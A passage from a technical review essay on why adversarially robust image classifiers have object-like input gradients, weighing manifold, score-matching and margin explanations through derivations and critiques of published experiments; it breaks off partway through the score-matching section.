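# Why Robust Classifiers Have Object-Like Gradients: Manifold, Score-Matching and Margin Accounts, and the Tests That Could Separate Them

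## The observation and the quantities involved

A neural network can classify a photograph differently when the photograph's pixels are altered too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example, and they have developed several ways of training networks to resist such alterations. This training also has an unintended effect on how strongly the output responds to each pixel. When those responses are displayed as a picture, an ordinary network's picture looks much like television static, while a resistant network's shows edges, contours and a recognisable trace of the object. Three proposed explanations all fit these pictures, so choosing among them requires other evidence.

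### Logits, softmax and input gradients

Write an image as a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A classifier for $C$ classes computes one real number per class from $x$, namely $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$. These scores are the logits. They can have any size and sign, and a final step, the softmax, converts them into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

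The predicted class is the one with the largest $p_i$, which is also the one with the largest logit.

An input gradient is the derivative of a chosen network output with respect to the input pixels, with the weights held fixed. It has as many entries as the image, so it can be displayed as one. A large positive entry means that the output rises steeply as that pixel brightens, and the entries together give the direction in which a small step raises the output fastest. The choice of output varies between papers.

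The logit gradient $\nabla f_i$ belongs to one class's score taken alone. The class-difference gradient $\nabla f_i - \nabla f_j$ gives the direction in which class $i$ gains fastest on class $j$; on the boundary between the two classes, where $f_i = f_j$, it stands perpendicular to that boundary. The loss gradient belongs to the cross-entropy loss, the quantity that training usually minimises. For an image with label $i$ the loss is $L = -\log p_i = -f_i + \log \sum_j e^{f_j}$, and differentiating it gives

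$$\nabla L = -\nabla f_i + \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j = \sum_{j \neq i} p_j\,(\nabla f_j - \nabla f_i)$$

The last step uses only the fact that the probabilities sum to one. The loss gradient is therefore a weighted sum of class-difference gradients. If a network gives a photograph of a cat the probabilities 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for truck, its loss gradient is 0.08 times the dog-minus-cat gradient plus 0.02 times the truck-minus-cat gradient. The weights add up to $1 - p_i$, here 0.10, so a confident network can have a very small loss gradient even where its logits respond strongly to the pixels.

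Logit gradients also differ from loss gradients and class-difference gradients in that the classifier's probabilities do not determine them. Adding the same function $h(x)$ to every logit changes each logit gradient by $\nabla h$, which can be anything, but the softmax cancels $h$, so the probabilities, the loss, the loss gradient and every class-difference gradient stay the same. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), which uses a classifier's gradients to steer image generation, cites a 2021 result of Srinivas and Fleuret that a standard classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy. The paper then argues that robust classifiers resist such manipulation because the attack used in their training depends on the model's gradients. This does not seem right for logit gradients. The attack follows the loss gradient, and $h$ cancels out of the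 loss at every image, perturbed or clean, so the training objective still does not constrain $h$.

### Training objectives

Standard training minimises the average loss over clean labelled images, $\mathbb{E}\,[L(x,y)]$. A standard model here means a classifier trained this way, and a robust model means one trained by any method that reduces its response to small input perturbations. Four such methods recur in this literature:

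- adversarial training: $\mathbb{E}\,\big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y)\big]$
- noise training: $\mathbb{E}\,\big[\mathbb{E}_{u}\, L(x+u, y)\big]$, with $u$ drawn from a Gaussian of standard deviation $\sigma$ per pixel
- gradient-norm penalty: $\mathbb{E}\,\big[L(x,y) + \lambda \|\nabla_x F(x)\|^2\big]$
- smoothness penalty: $\mathbb{E}\,\big[L(x,y) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_u \|F(x+u) - F(x)\|^2\big]$

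The list follows *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), in which Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju trained the same architecture under all four. $F(x)$ is the network's output, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty.

Adversarial training requires maximising the loss over allowed perturbations, which cannot be done exactly for a deep network. The usual approximation, described in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2023), alternates between updating the perturbation and updating the weights. With the weights fixed, projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small steps along the loss gradient, bringing the perturbation back within the permitted radius $\varepsilon$ after each one. The weights are then updated to lower the loss on the perturbed input.

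The four objectives are similar when perturbations and noise are small. For a small Euclidean radius $\varepsilon$, the worst perturbation raises the loss by about $\varepsilon \|\nabla L\|$, so adversarial training penalises the norm of the loss gradient. For small noise, the smoothness penalty is about $\lambda\sigma^2\|\nabla F\|^2$, which is also a gradient-norm penalty. Srinivas and colleagues note that noise training has a similar equivalence in the limit of infinitely many noise samples. The methods differ at larger radii and noise levels, where a linear approximation of the network fails.

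They also diverge depending on how one measures a perturbation. If the adversary may change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ (an $\ell_\infty$ constraint), training penalises the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which favours gradients with few large entries. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, for networks with one hidden layer and a training method closely related to adversarial training. In their experiments on much deeper networks, larger $\ell_\infty$ budgets gave sparser gradients, whereas training against Euclidean perturbations did not increase Hoyer sparsity, one of the two sparsity indices they used. Some of the clean look of a robust model's gradient may therefore come from the kind of perturbation used in training, and a sparse gradient does not necessarily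 depict the object.

### Noise in training and noise at prediction

Noise training alters the weights. Once it is over, the network looks at a clean image once and answers. Randomized smoothing leaves the weights alone and changes how the prediction comes about: it runs the network on many noisy copies of the image and combines the results. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take the majority vote, and they prove that the vote cannot change within a Euclidean radius

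$$R = \tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of noisy copies that go to the top class and the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, average the outputs instead, $\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_u[f(x+u)]$. The gradient of that average is the average of the gradients at the noisy copies.

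The two procedures are easy to confuse. The guarantee is useful only if the underlying network classifies noisy images well, so people who smooth a model usually train it with noise first, and a "smoothed model" in a paper has generally had both treatments. Srinivas and colleagues also call the noise-training objective "randomized smoothing". A finding about smoothed models has to be checked separately for models that were only trained with noise.

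### How the observation arose

The earliest reports date from 2017, before the current terms were in use. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov et al., 2017) found that averaging gradient maps over noisy copies of an image made them cleaner. Adding noise during training also sharpened the maps, and the two effects added up. Of the four combinations, noise in both places gave the most coherent map. Later that year, Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised input gradients directly in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. Their networks resisted adversarial examples made to fool other models and had gradients that were easier to interpret. When an attack did fool these networks, human raters found the mistakes more legitimate.

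Most later work cites *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which plotted loss gradients for standard and adversarially trained networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The adversarially trained networks' gradients followed edges and other features a person would pick out, while the standard networks' gradients had no coherent pattern. Tsipras and colleagues only clipped and rescaled the gradients for display. They then moved images along the gradient much further than the training radius. With a robust network the result looked like a member of another class, whereas with a standard network it looked like the original plus noise.

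Tsipras and colleagues, who called their experiments exploratory, suggested that because people ignore small perturbations, a network trained to ignore them too will rely on features that people use. A toy problem in the same paper illustrates part of this. One input feature matches the label 95% of the time, and many others each carry a very weak signal. A linear classifier that averages the weak features exceeds 99% accuracy, but an adversary can reverse all of them with tiny changes. Adversarial training instead yields a classifier that relies on the single reliable feature and is 95% accurate. The input gradient of a linear score is its weight vector, so robust training in this problem turns a gradient spread thinly over many inputs into one concentrated on the reliable feature. This explains why the gradient changes, but not why it comes to look like the object in photographs.

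A year later, much the same group used the effect to generate and edit images. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) drew a blurry random seed from a Gaussian fitted to the images of one class. They then followed the gradient of an adversarially trained classifier to lower the loss for that class, staying within a fixed distance of the seed. This produced recognisable dogs and birds. With small changes to the objective, they used the same classifier to fill in missing regions, turn horses into zebras and turn sketches into photographic images. The ImageNet classifier used to generate the samples was only 45% accurate.

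On ImageNet, the generated images reached an Inception Score of 259, against 233 for BigGAN, then the leading generator. This score rewards images that a separate network labels confidently and with a variety of labels across the set. The images did far worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4, where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues sensibly attribute the gap to the samples being in effect adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too, including the one that computes the Inception Score. They also report a failure in which a robust horse-and-zebra classifier had learned to rely on the background, so following its gradient changed the scenery instead of the animal.

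Kaur and colleagues gave the effect its name, perceptually-aligned gradients, in the course of showing that smoothed networks have it too.

### Three phenomena under one name

The name has since spread over several things. Srinivas and colleagues separate them:

1. Gradients that highlight relevant features. The input gradient of a robust model, computed once at a natural image, picks out what a person would consider relevant and passes over distractors, meaning content that varies independently of the label.
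2. Images produced by following gradients. Many small steps toward a class yield something that looks like that class.
3. Sharper maps after averaging over noise. The gradient averaged over noisy copies of an image looks cleaner than the gradient at the image itself.

These involve different computations. Synthesis adds up gradients along a path of images. Most of these images are not natural photographs, and some paths start from coloured blur, so the success of synthesis depends on how the network behaves far from the data. Averaging gradients over noise helps even with a standard network, so its benefit doesn't depend on robust training. Papers also differ in which output they differentiate. Tsipras and colleagues displayed loss gradients. Kaur and colleagues maximized a single logit after finding that this gave more compelling images than the cross-entropy loss, and Srinivas and colleagues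 also used pre-softmax outputs. An explanation of one phenomenon may extend to the others, but showing that it does requires a separate argument.

Measures of perceptual alignment were slow to develop. Ganz and colleagues apply the term to the input gradients themselves, but they judge whether a model has the property by running a large targeted attack and looking at the resulting image. They call alignment a qualitative trait with no metric and point out that countless different directions would make an image look more like a given class. From here on, perceptual alignment means that the input gradients resemble features a person would see in the image.

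### What needs explaining

According to the manifold account, natural images lie near a low-dimensional surface in pixel space, the data manifold, and robust training suppresses the classifier's response to steps off this surface more than its response to steps along it. The remaining gradient would therefore lie along the surface. According to the score-matching account, a robust classifier's gradient approximates the score, which is the gradient of the log probability density of the data, and so points toward more probable images. According to the margin account, robust training increases the distance from each image to the nearest decision boundary, and the gradient becomes more aligned with the image as this distance grows.

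The question is still open, although some papers that use robust gradients treat it as settled. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) presents the manifold account as the mechanism and builds on it. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi instead cite the work behind the margin account, and describe its evidence as coming from MNIST-scale settings. Lunk and colleagues (2026) derive sparse gradients from the training objective without using any of the three accounts.

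An observation favours one account only if a rival does not also predict it. All three accounts predict that a robust model's gradient resembles the object, so this resemblance cannot separate them. Two models with equal margins but very different alignment would count against the margin account, because distance to the boundary could not fully explain the alignment. A gradient that lay along the data manifold but pointed in a very different direction from the score would count against the score-matching account but not the manifold account. Any such result would also have to be stated for a specific gradient, because adding the same function to all the logits can change how a logit gradient looks without changing any class-difference gradient.

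## The manifold account: gradients lie along the data

The manifold account began with linear classifiers, where the gradient and the decision boundary are easy to picture together. A linear classifier for two classes computes $w \cdot x + b$ and picks the class by the sign of the result. Its input gradient is the weight vector $w$, which is perpendicular to the flat boundary, so tilting the boundary turns the gradient by the same angle.

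### Boundary tilting

Images vary a great deal in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, showed that a linear boundary can lean far over along a low-variance direction and still label nearly every image as before. Let $z$ be a unit vector along which the images do not vary at all, let $v$ be a unit vector perpendicular to it, and tilt the boundary by an angle $\theta$:

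$$w_\theta = \cos\theta\; v + \sin\theta\; z$$

If pixels are measured from the average image, $z \cdot x = 0$ for every image. With the bias scaled to match, each score becomes $\cos\theta\,(v \cdot x + b)$. For any tilt under 90 degrees, this is the untilted score times a positive number, so no label changes. But at 81 degrees the gradient points almost entirely along $z$, a direction in which the images do not vary. Because $w_\theta$ has length one, the absolute value of the score is the distance to the boundary. At 81 degrees, each image is only 16% as far from the boundary as it was without the tilt, so a proportionally smaller perturbation can change its label.

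Real images vary at least slightly in most directions, so some labels do change. For normally distributed data with variances $s_v$ and $s_z$ along the two directions, and a boundary through the centre of the data, tilting from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ changes the labels of a fraction

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\Big[\arctan\big(\sqrt{s_z/s_v}\,\tan\theta\big)\Big]_{\theta_1}^{\theta_2}$$

of the images. If the variance along $z$ is a millionth of the variance along $v$, a tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes 0.2% of them.

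Tanay and Griffin then looked for tilting in practice. They trained linear support vector machines to tell handwritten 3s from 7s at seven levels of regularisation, and measured the angle between each weight vector and the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. The angle was about 4 degrees under the strongest regularisation, where the weights looked like one digit subtracted from the other, and about 83 degrees under the weakest, where they looked like random noise. The noisy weights lay mostly in directions of low variance, and the classifiers that had them made more errors on test images than a moderately regularised one. None of the classifiers tilted along directions of exactly zero variance, where tilting does not help fit the training images.

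Tanay and Griffin only conjectured a non-linear equivalent for deep networks. They also found that penalising the weights helps only when the classifier works directly on pixels. After they rescaled the inputs to equalise variances, the same penalty left the boundary strongly tilted. This suggests why robust training might succeed in a deep network where an ordinary weight penalty does not, since robust training measures perturbations in pixels whatever the network's depth.

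### Adversarial training and the tilt

Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, proposed that adversarial training removes the tilt from deep networks' decision boundaries. They reasoned that a network is robust when only large perturbations change its predictions, which happens when the classes are roughly mirror images across the boundary. The loss gradient is generally perpendicular to the boundary, so without the tilt it runs along the manifold from one class towards the other.

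Kim and colleagues checked the idea on points in the plane drawn from two Gaussians. A two-layer network trained only on these points learned a boundary tilted along the low-variance direction, and attacks pushed points away from the data. Adversarial training straightened the boundary, more so with the stronger of two adversaries, and attacks then moved points towards the other class. They present this as a sanity check, and a two-dimensional example cannot show much more than that.

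Their main evidence comes from image networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. For each dataset they trained a VAE-GAN, a generative network whose encoder compresses an image $x$ into a short code and whose decoder rebuilds it as $\pi(x)$. The code had 10 numbers for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 128 for CIFAR-10. They used the reconstruction error $\|x - \pi(x)\|$ as the distance from $x$ to the manifold, since the decoder can produce only a limited family of images. On all three datasets, adversarial examples made against adversarially trained networks lay closer to the manifold than those made against standard networks. Training against a stronger adversary brought them closer still.

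This is indirect evidence about gradients. Kim and colleagues treat the difference between an image and its adversarial example as the loss gradient, which is accurate for one small step. But they generated the examples they analysed using 40 steps and a Euclidean radius of 12, with pixels running from −1 to 1. That radius is 7.5 times the largest they trained against on CIFAR-10, and three times the largest on the other two datasets. Over such a distance, the attack adds up gradients from many points, few of which need to be near a natural image. The result is therefore better evidence about images produced by following gradients than about the gradient at a natural image.

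*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) reports what fraction of the gradient itself lies in the estimated tangent space at each image, meaning the directions in which the image can change slightly without leaving the manifold. In one comparison the fraction was 0.68 for an adversarially trained model and 0.31 for a standard one. Adversarial training against Euclidean perturbations raised the fraction on every task tested. The shift towards the manifold therefore also appears without a long attack, although a substantial part of the robust gradient still lies outside the estimated tangent space.

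### Off-manifold robustness and gradient alignment

Srinivas and colleagues restated the account in terms of noise. Let $f$ be one output of the network, and let $P_x$ be the matrix that projects a vector onto the tangent space at $x$. The matrix $P_x^\perp = I - P_x$ then keeps the perpendicular part. For random noise $u$, write $u_{\text{off}} = P_x^\perp u$. They call a model $\rho_1$-off-manifold robust if

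$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2} \le \rho_1$$

The fraction compares the response to the off-manifold part of the noise with the response to all of it. They say that a model has $\rho_2$-on-manifold aligned gradients if

$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x) - P_x \nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2} \le \rho_2$$

This fraction is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. It is zero when the gradient lies in the tangent space.

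Their Theorem 1 states that for Gaussian noise, the two properties are equivalent with $\rho_1 = \rho_2$ as the standard deviation $\sigma$ goes to zero. For small noise, $f(x+u) - f(x) \approx g \cdot u$, where $g = \nabla f(x)$. Gaussian noise of equal variance in every direction has $\mathbb{E}[uu^\top] = \sigma^2 I$, so $\mathbb{E}(g \cdot u)^2 = \sigma^2\|g\|^2$. Since $g \cdot P_x^\perp u = (P_x^\perp g) \cdot u$, the off-manifold response is $\sigma^2\|P_x^\perp g\|^2$. Dividing the second quantity by the first cancels $\sigma^2$ and leaves $\|P_x^\perp g\|^2 / \|g\|^2$, which is the fraction in the second definition. If a gradient has a component of length 3 along the manifold and one of length 4 perpendicular to it, both fractions are 16/25, or 0.64.

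Theorem 1 is therefore an identity. It holds for any smooth function with a non-zero gradient, including an untrained network, and for any subspace chosen as the tangent space. Off-manifold robustness cannot cause gradients to align with the manifold, because the two are the same quantity measured in different ways. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* obscures this by describing gradients as "forced" into the tangent space when a classifier is trained to be more robust off the manifold than on it. The empirical claim is that the usual robust objectives lower the off-manifold fraction even though they are not defined in terms of a manifold.

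The identity also covers only very small noise. Extending it to larger noise requires assumptions about the manifold's curvature, because a larger step off a curved manifold can land near another part of it. Srinivas and colleagues expect image manifolds to be smooth enough for the extension to hold.

### Bayes-optimal classifiers and the signal manifold

A gradient in the tangent space need not look like the object. Changing the background also moves an image along the manifold, since a cat on a different carpet is still a natural image. Srinivas and colleagues therefore distinguish the signal manifold from the data manifold. They assume that a mask can divide each image's pixels into a signal and a distractor, and they choose the mask that does this with the fewest signal pixels.

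Theorem 2 states that the input gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier lie on the signal manifold. Such a classifier outputs the true probability of each class given the image. By Bayes' rule, the gradient of its log probability is

$$\nabla \log p(y{=}i \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid y{=}i) - \sum_j p(y{=}j \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(x \mid y{=}j)$$

Each term on the right is the gradient of the log density of one class of images. Srinivas and colleagues treat these gradients as tangent to the data manifold, so their combination is tangent too. They then apply the mask. If the distractor part $d(x)$ of the gradient is the same for every class, it contributes $d(x) - \sum_j p(y{=}j \mid x)\, d(x)$, which is zero because the probabilities sum to one.

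Both steps need more justification than the paper gives. The proof takes tangency to hold "by definition", but a density confined to the manifold is zero everywhere else, so the gradient of its logarithm is undefined in the perpendicular directions. Srinivas and colleagues avoid this by adding a little noise to the data, which makes the density positive everywhere. At an image off the manifold, though, the gradient of the noisy log density also has a component pointing back towards the manifold. The subtraction removes that component only if it is the same for every class, which is plausible when all the classes share one manifold but less so when each has its own.

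The distractor step has a clearer gap, because independence from the label does not guarantee that $d(x)$ is the same for every class. Suppose the classes differ in how bright an object's surface is, the lighting adds to this brightness, and the background shows only the lighting. The background alone carries no information about the class, so it counts as a distractor. Yet the best classifier subtracts the background's brightness from the object's, so its gradient with respect to the background is not zero. The theorem holds if the background adds no information about the class once the object is known.

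Some datasets may also have no distractor to remove. Srinivas and colleagues note that ordinary MNIST has none, since the whole digit is informative and the rest is blank, and that in datasets with many varied classes the backgrounds often correlate with the labels. They hypothesize that gradients are perceptually aligned if and only if they lie on the signal manifold.

Other authors use "manifold" to mean a different surface. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that use a generator to reconstruct pictures of a network's training classes. It found that networks were more vulnerable to these attacks when their loss gradients aligned better with the tangent space of the generator's outputs. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) point out in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* that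 this is not the same as alignment with the signal manifold.

### Why an isotropic penalty would act mostly off the manifold

Robust training treats every direction in pixel space alike, so it is not obvious why it should reduce a classifier's response to changes off the manifold more than to changes along it. Srinivas and colleagues give two arguments.

One concerns the gradient-norm penalty. The on-manifold and off-manifold parts of a gradient are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up and the objective splits:

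$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{L(x,y) + \lambda\|\nabla^{\text{on}} f(x)\|^2}_{\text{on the manifold}} + \underbrace{\lambda\|\nabla^{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2}_{\text{off the manifold}}\Big]$$

The training images all lie on the data manifold, so the network's output has to change along it to separate the classes. Shrinking the on-manifold gradient therefore raises the classification loss. The off-manifold gradient has no effect on the loss at any training image, so the penalty can shrink it without raising that loss. The argument assumes that a network can adjust the two gradients independently, which weights shared across the whole image may not allow. Theorem 2 also concerns the signal manifold rather than the data manifold, and Srinivas and colleagues say that the argument may be inexact where the two differ. The argument makes the testable prediction that accuracy should fall once training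 starts to suppress the on-manifold response too.

The other argument uses a linear model trained with squared error and weight decay, a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ on the weights. Any component of $w$ perpendicular to all the training images adds to the penalty without changing the predictions on them, so the best $w$ has no such component and is a weighted sum of training images, $w = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$. If the data fill only a subspace, the gradient lies in that subspace and perturbations perpendicular to it have no effect. Without weight decay, gradient descent leaves any perpendicular component at its random starting value, because no training image produces an update in that direction. A deep network may keep a similar perpendicular component, though the linear proof does not establish this. Srinivas and colleagues add that inputs uncorrelated with the label receive zero weight. The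 lighting example contradicts this as well, since its background is uncorrelated with the label but still useful.

They acknowledge that neither argument is a rigorous explanation for deep networks, so the case rests on measurement.

### Measuring responses on and off the manifold

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with robustness terms of increasing strength and 10 random seeds. They estimated a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image using an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to 128 numbers and reconstructs them. They then projected random noise onto either the tangent space or the directions perpendicular to it, and measured how much a perturbation of fixed length changed the network's output.

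With little or no robust training, the networks responded more strongly off the manifold than along it. As robust training got stronger, the off-manifold response fell steadily while the on-manifold response stayed about constant, until the on-manifold response was the larger of the two. Even stronger training reduced the on-manifold response as well, and accuracy then fell steeply, as the penalty argument predicts. The pattern was the same for the gradient-norm penalty, noise training and adversarial training.

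The reversal is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a network just past it can still have a gradient that lies mostly off the manifold. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so there are 128 tangent directions and 2,944 perpendicular ones. A random perturbation of fixed length spreads over all the directions available to it, so equal responses to small on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations mean that the gradient is equally strong per direction. About 96% of its squared length is then off the manifold, the same share as for a gradient pointing in a random direction. For half of the squared length to lie along the manifold, the on-manifold response would have to be nearly five times the off-manifold one. The experiment does establish the trend that the account needs.

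To see whether the trend accompanies perceptual alignment, Srinivas and colleagues compared the networks' gradients with the score, which they estimated from a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise from images. They judged similarity with LPIPS, which compares two pictures by the activations that they produce in another image network. Both the tangent space and LPIPS can mislead. Similarity rose with the strength of training, peaked, and then declined, which gave three regimes:

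| Regime | Off-manifold response | On-manifold response | Accuracy | Similarity to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | falling, still above on-manifold | about constant | high | rising |
| Bayes-aligned | below on-manifold | about constant | high | highest |
| Excessive | falling | falling | drops steeply | falling |

A reduced version of ImageNet showed the same rise and decline. On full-size ImageNet, similarity rose with robustness across existing adversarially trained networks.

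Theorem 1 concerns a ratio, which can stay the same while both responses shrink, so it does not explain the decline. Srinivas and colleagues explain the decline by comparison with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which still has to respond to changes along the manifold. An excessively robust network has lost some of that response. Because they used the score as the reference, the peak fits the score-matching account at least as well as the manifold account.

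The gradient the paper plots also differs from the one in its theorem. Theorem 2 concerns the gradient of a log probability, which depends only on differences between class logits. The main CIFAR-10 comparison used the sum of all ten logit gradients, which the probabilities do not determine. Repeating the comparison with the predicted class's logit and a class-conditional diffusion model made no qualitative difference, but the probabilities do not determine a single logit's gradient either. The evidence for the signal manifold in particular is weaker still. It comes from a small experiment in which a robust network was relatively insensitive to noise on a letter added to MNIST digits.

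### Removing pixels and retraining

Kim and colleagues found no such peak when they tested whether gradients identify useful pixels. They ranked the pixels of CIFAR-10 images by a network's loss gradient, replaced the highest-ranked ones with a constant, and trained new networks on the altered images. If the ranking is good, these networks should lose more accuracy than networks trained after random pixels are removed. They also tried keeping the highest-ranked pixels and removing the rest, which should preserve accuracy if the ranking is good.

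Scores on both tests mostly rose with the strength of the adversary used in training, while accuracy on clean images fell. The one exception was the plain loss gradient of networks trained against Euclidean perturbations, when only the top-ranked pixels were kept. Multiplying that gradient by the image restored the usual trend.

These results do not directly contradict the three regimes. Retraining tests only the order of the pixels, so a gradient can do well by putting its largest values on the object even if it looks little like the score function. The adversaries may also have been too weak to reach the excessive regime. The accuracy results fit less well, because accuracy fell almost steadily as the retraining scores rose. If a network could remove its off-manifold response without losing accuracy, there should be a range of training strengths over which gradients improve and accuracy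 does not fall. However, Kim and colleagues used a small network with 73.6% accuracy under standard training, and it may not have been flexible enough to change only its off-manifold response.

### Samples from robust networks

A result in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) seems at first to contradict the account. The paper examines 18 CIFAR-10 networks, ranging from standard to highly robust. It defines a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9, although most of these inputs are images that no camera would take. To sample from this set, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli started from uniform random noise and followed the gradient of the class's log probability until the probability passed 0.9.

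They used the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of the samples' covariance matrix to estimate how many dimensions the samples fill, as $(\sum_j\lambda_j)^2 / \sum_j\lambda_j^2$. By this measure, natural images of one class fill about 10 dimensions. Samples from a standard network filled about 3,060 of the available 3,072, and samples from the most robust networks filled about 250.

They measured the overlap between two subspaces by averaging the cosines of the angles between them. One subspace was spanned by the principal directions that account for 90% of the variance in natural images, and the other by the same number of leading directions from the samples. The overlap was at chance for standard networks and only slightly above chance for the most robust ones.

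This does not contradict the manifold account, because Salvatore and colleagues did not measure gradients at natural images. Each sample is its starting noise plus a sum of gradient steps. A standard network becomes confident after the sample has moved very little, so its samples remain close to their starting noise. That noise varies equally in all directions, with a variance of 1/12 per pixel value, and the eigenvalues for standard networks cluster near 0.1. The noise alone would give chance overlap, whatever the gradients look like.

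The robust networks are more informative because their samples travel much further. In the classes whose samples filled the fewest dimensions, the squared distance was about 600, more than the 512 expected between two random points. Low overlap after such a long path suggests that gradients far from the data do not keep to the main directions of natural images. This still does not test tangent spaces, because the tangent space of a curved manifold changes from image to image and can contain directions outside the main ones for the whole dataset. Some of the most robust networks' samples in these classes were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer, so low average overlap does not rule out object-like results.

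The finding does limit what the account can explain. Even if robust gradients lie along the manifold at photographs, that would not explain why following them from noise sometimes produces an animal. Contradicting the account itself would require projecting the gradients of these same robust networks at natural images onto local tangent spaces, and finding that the share lying in those spaces is no larger than it would be for a random direction.

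## The score-matching account: gradients approximate the data density's gradient

The score-matching account predicts that gradients point towards images that are more probable under the data distribution. This is more specific than predicting that they lie along the data manifold, because a gradient that lies along the manifold can still point in any direction along it. The account starts from the observation that an ordinary classifier's logits can also describe which images are probable.

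### Logits as log densities

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed that the logits of any classifier also define a joint density over images and labels:

$$q(x, y{=}i) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}\,dx$$

Here $q$ is the density that the network implies, and $p$ is the density of the data. The constant $Z$ makes the total probability one. It is finite because pixel values are bounded, but computing it for real images is infeasible. Summing over the labels gives the density of images alone, $q(x) = \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}/Z$. Dividing the joint density by $q(x)$ cancels $Z$ and gives the softmax, so the classifier's predictions are unchanged.

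Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, used this density to interpret gradients. Within class $i$,

$$\log q(x \mid y{=}i) = f_i(x) - \log Z - \log q(y{=}i)$$

The last two terms do not depend on the image, so $\nabla \log q(x \mid y{=}i) = \nabla f_i(x)$. The logit gradient is exactly the score of class $i$ under the network's implied density.

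This is only algebra, since any function from images to $C$ numbers, even an untrained network, defines some $q$. Srinivas and Fleuret's empirical hypothesis is that input gradients look structured when $q$ is close to $p$. For robust models, the account includes the further claim that robust training brings $q$ closer to $p$.

### What classification leaves undetermined

Adding the same function $h(x)$ to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged, but it multiplies every class's implied density by $e^{h(x)}$, up to a constant. If $q(x)$ is the network's original implied density of images, choosing $h = \log r - \log q$ changes it to any positive density $r(x)$. The same classifier is therefore compatible with a density that is high on photographs or one that is high on static.

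A one-dimensional example shows the effect on gradients. Let two equally common classes have normal distributions with variance 1 and means 1 and −1. Their log densities, up to a constant, are $-(x-1)^2/2$ and $-(x+1)^2/2$. Using these as logits gives the best possible classifier, but so does using $x$ and $-x$, because the difference between the two logits is $2x$ in both cases. At $x = 3$, the score of the class with mean 1 is −2, which points back towards the mean, while the gradient of the logit $x$ is +1, which points away from it. The gradient of the difference between the logits is 2 for both pairs.

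Grathwohl and colleagues call $h$ an "extra degree of freedom" and use it to build a classifier that can also generate images. They train a network on the cross-entropy loss and, because that loss does not constrain the density $q(x)$, also train it to raise $\log q(x)$ on real images. On CIFAR-10 their model reached 92.9% accuracy, compared with 93.6% for the same architecture trained only to classify. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) still divides the training objective into a classification term and a density term.

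Something must still choose $h$ in an ordinary network, and the last layer suggests what. Most networks compute $f_k(x) = w_k \cdot g(x)$, where $g(x)$ is the vector of features from the layer before. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $f_k$ is $p_k - 1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for each other class, and these derivatives sum to zero. Under gradient descent, the updates to the vectors $w_k$ therefore cancel when added together, so $\sum_k w_k$ keeps its starting value, and weight decay shrinks that value towards zero. The logits then sum to roughly zero at every image, as $x$ and $-x$ do. When they do,

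$$\nabla f_i = \frac{1}{C}\sum_j \big(\nabla f_i - \nabla f_j\big)$$

and a logit gradient is just an average of class-difference gradients. Optimisers that rescale each weight's update separately can break this pattern, as can penalties on the logits themselves.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

The account can therefore mean two things. The strong claim is that each logit gradient approximates the score of its class in the data:

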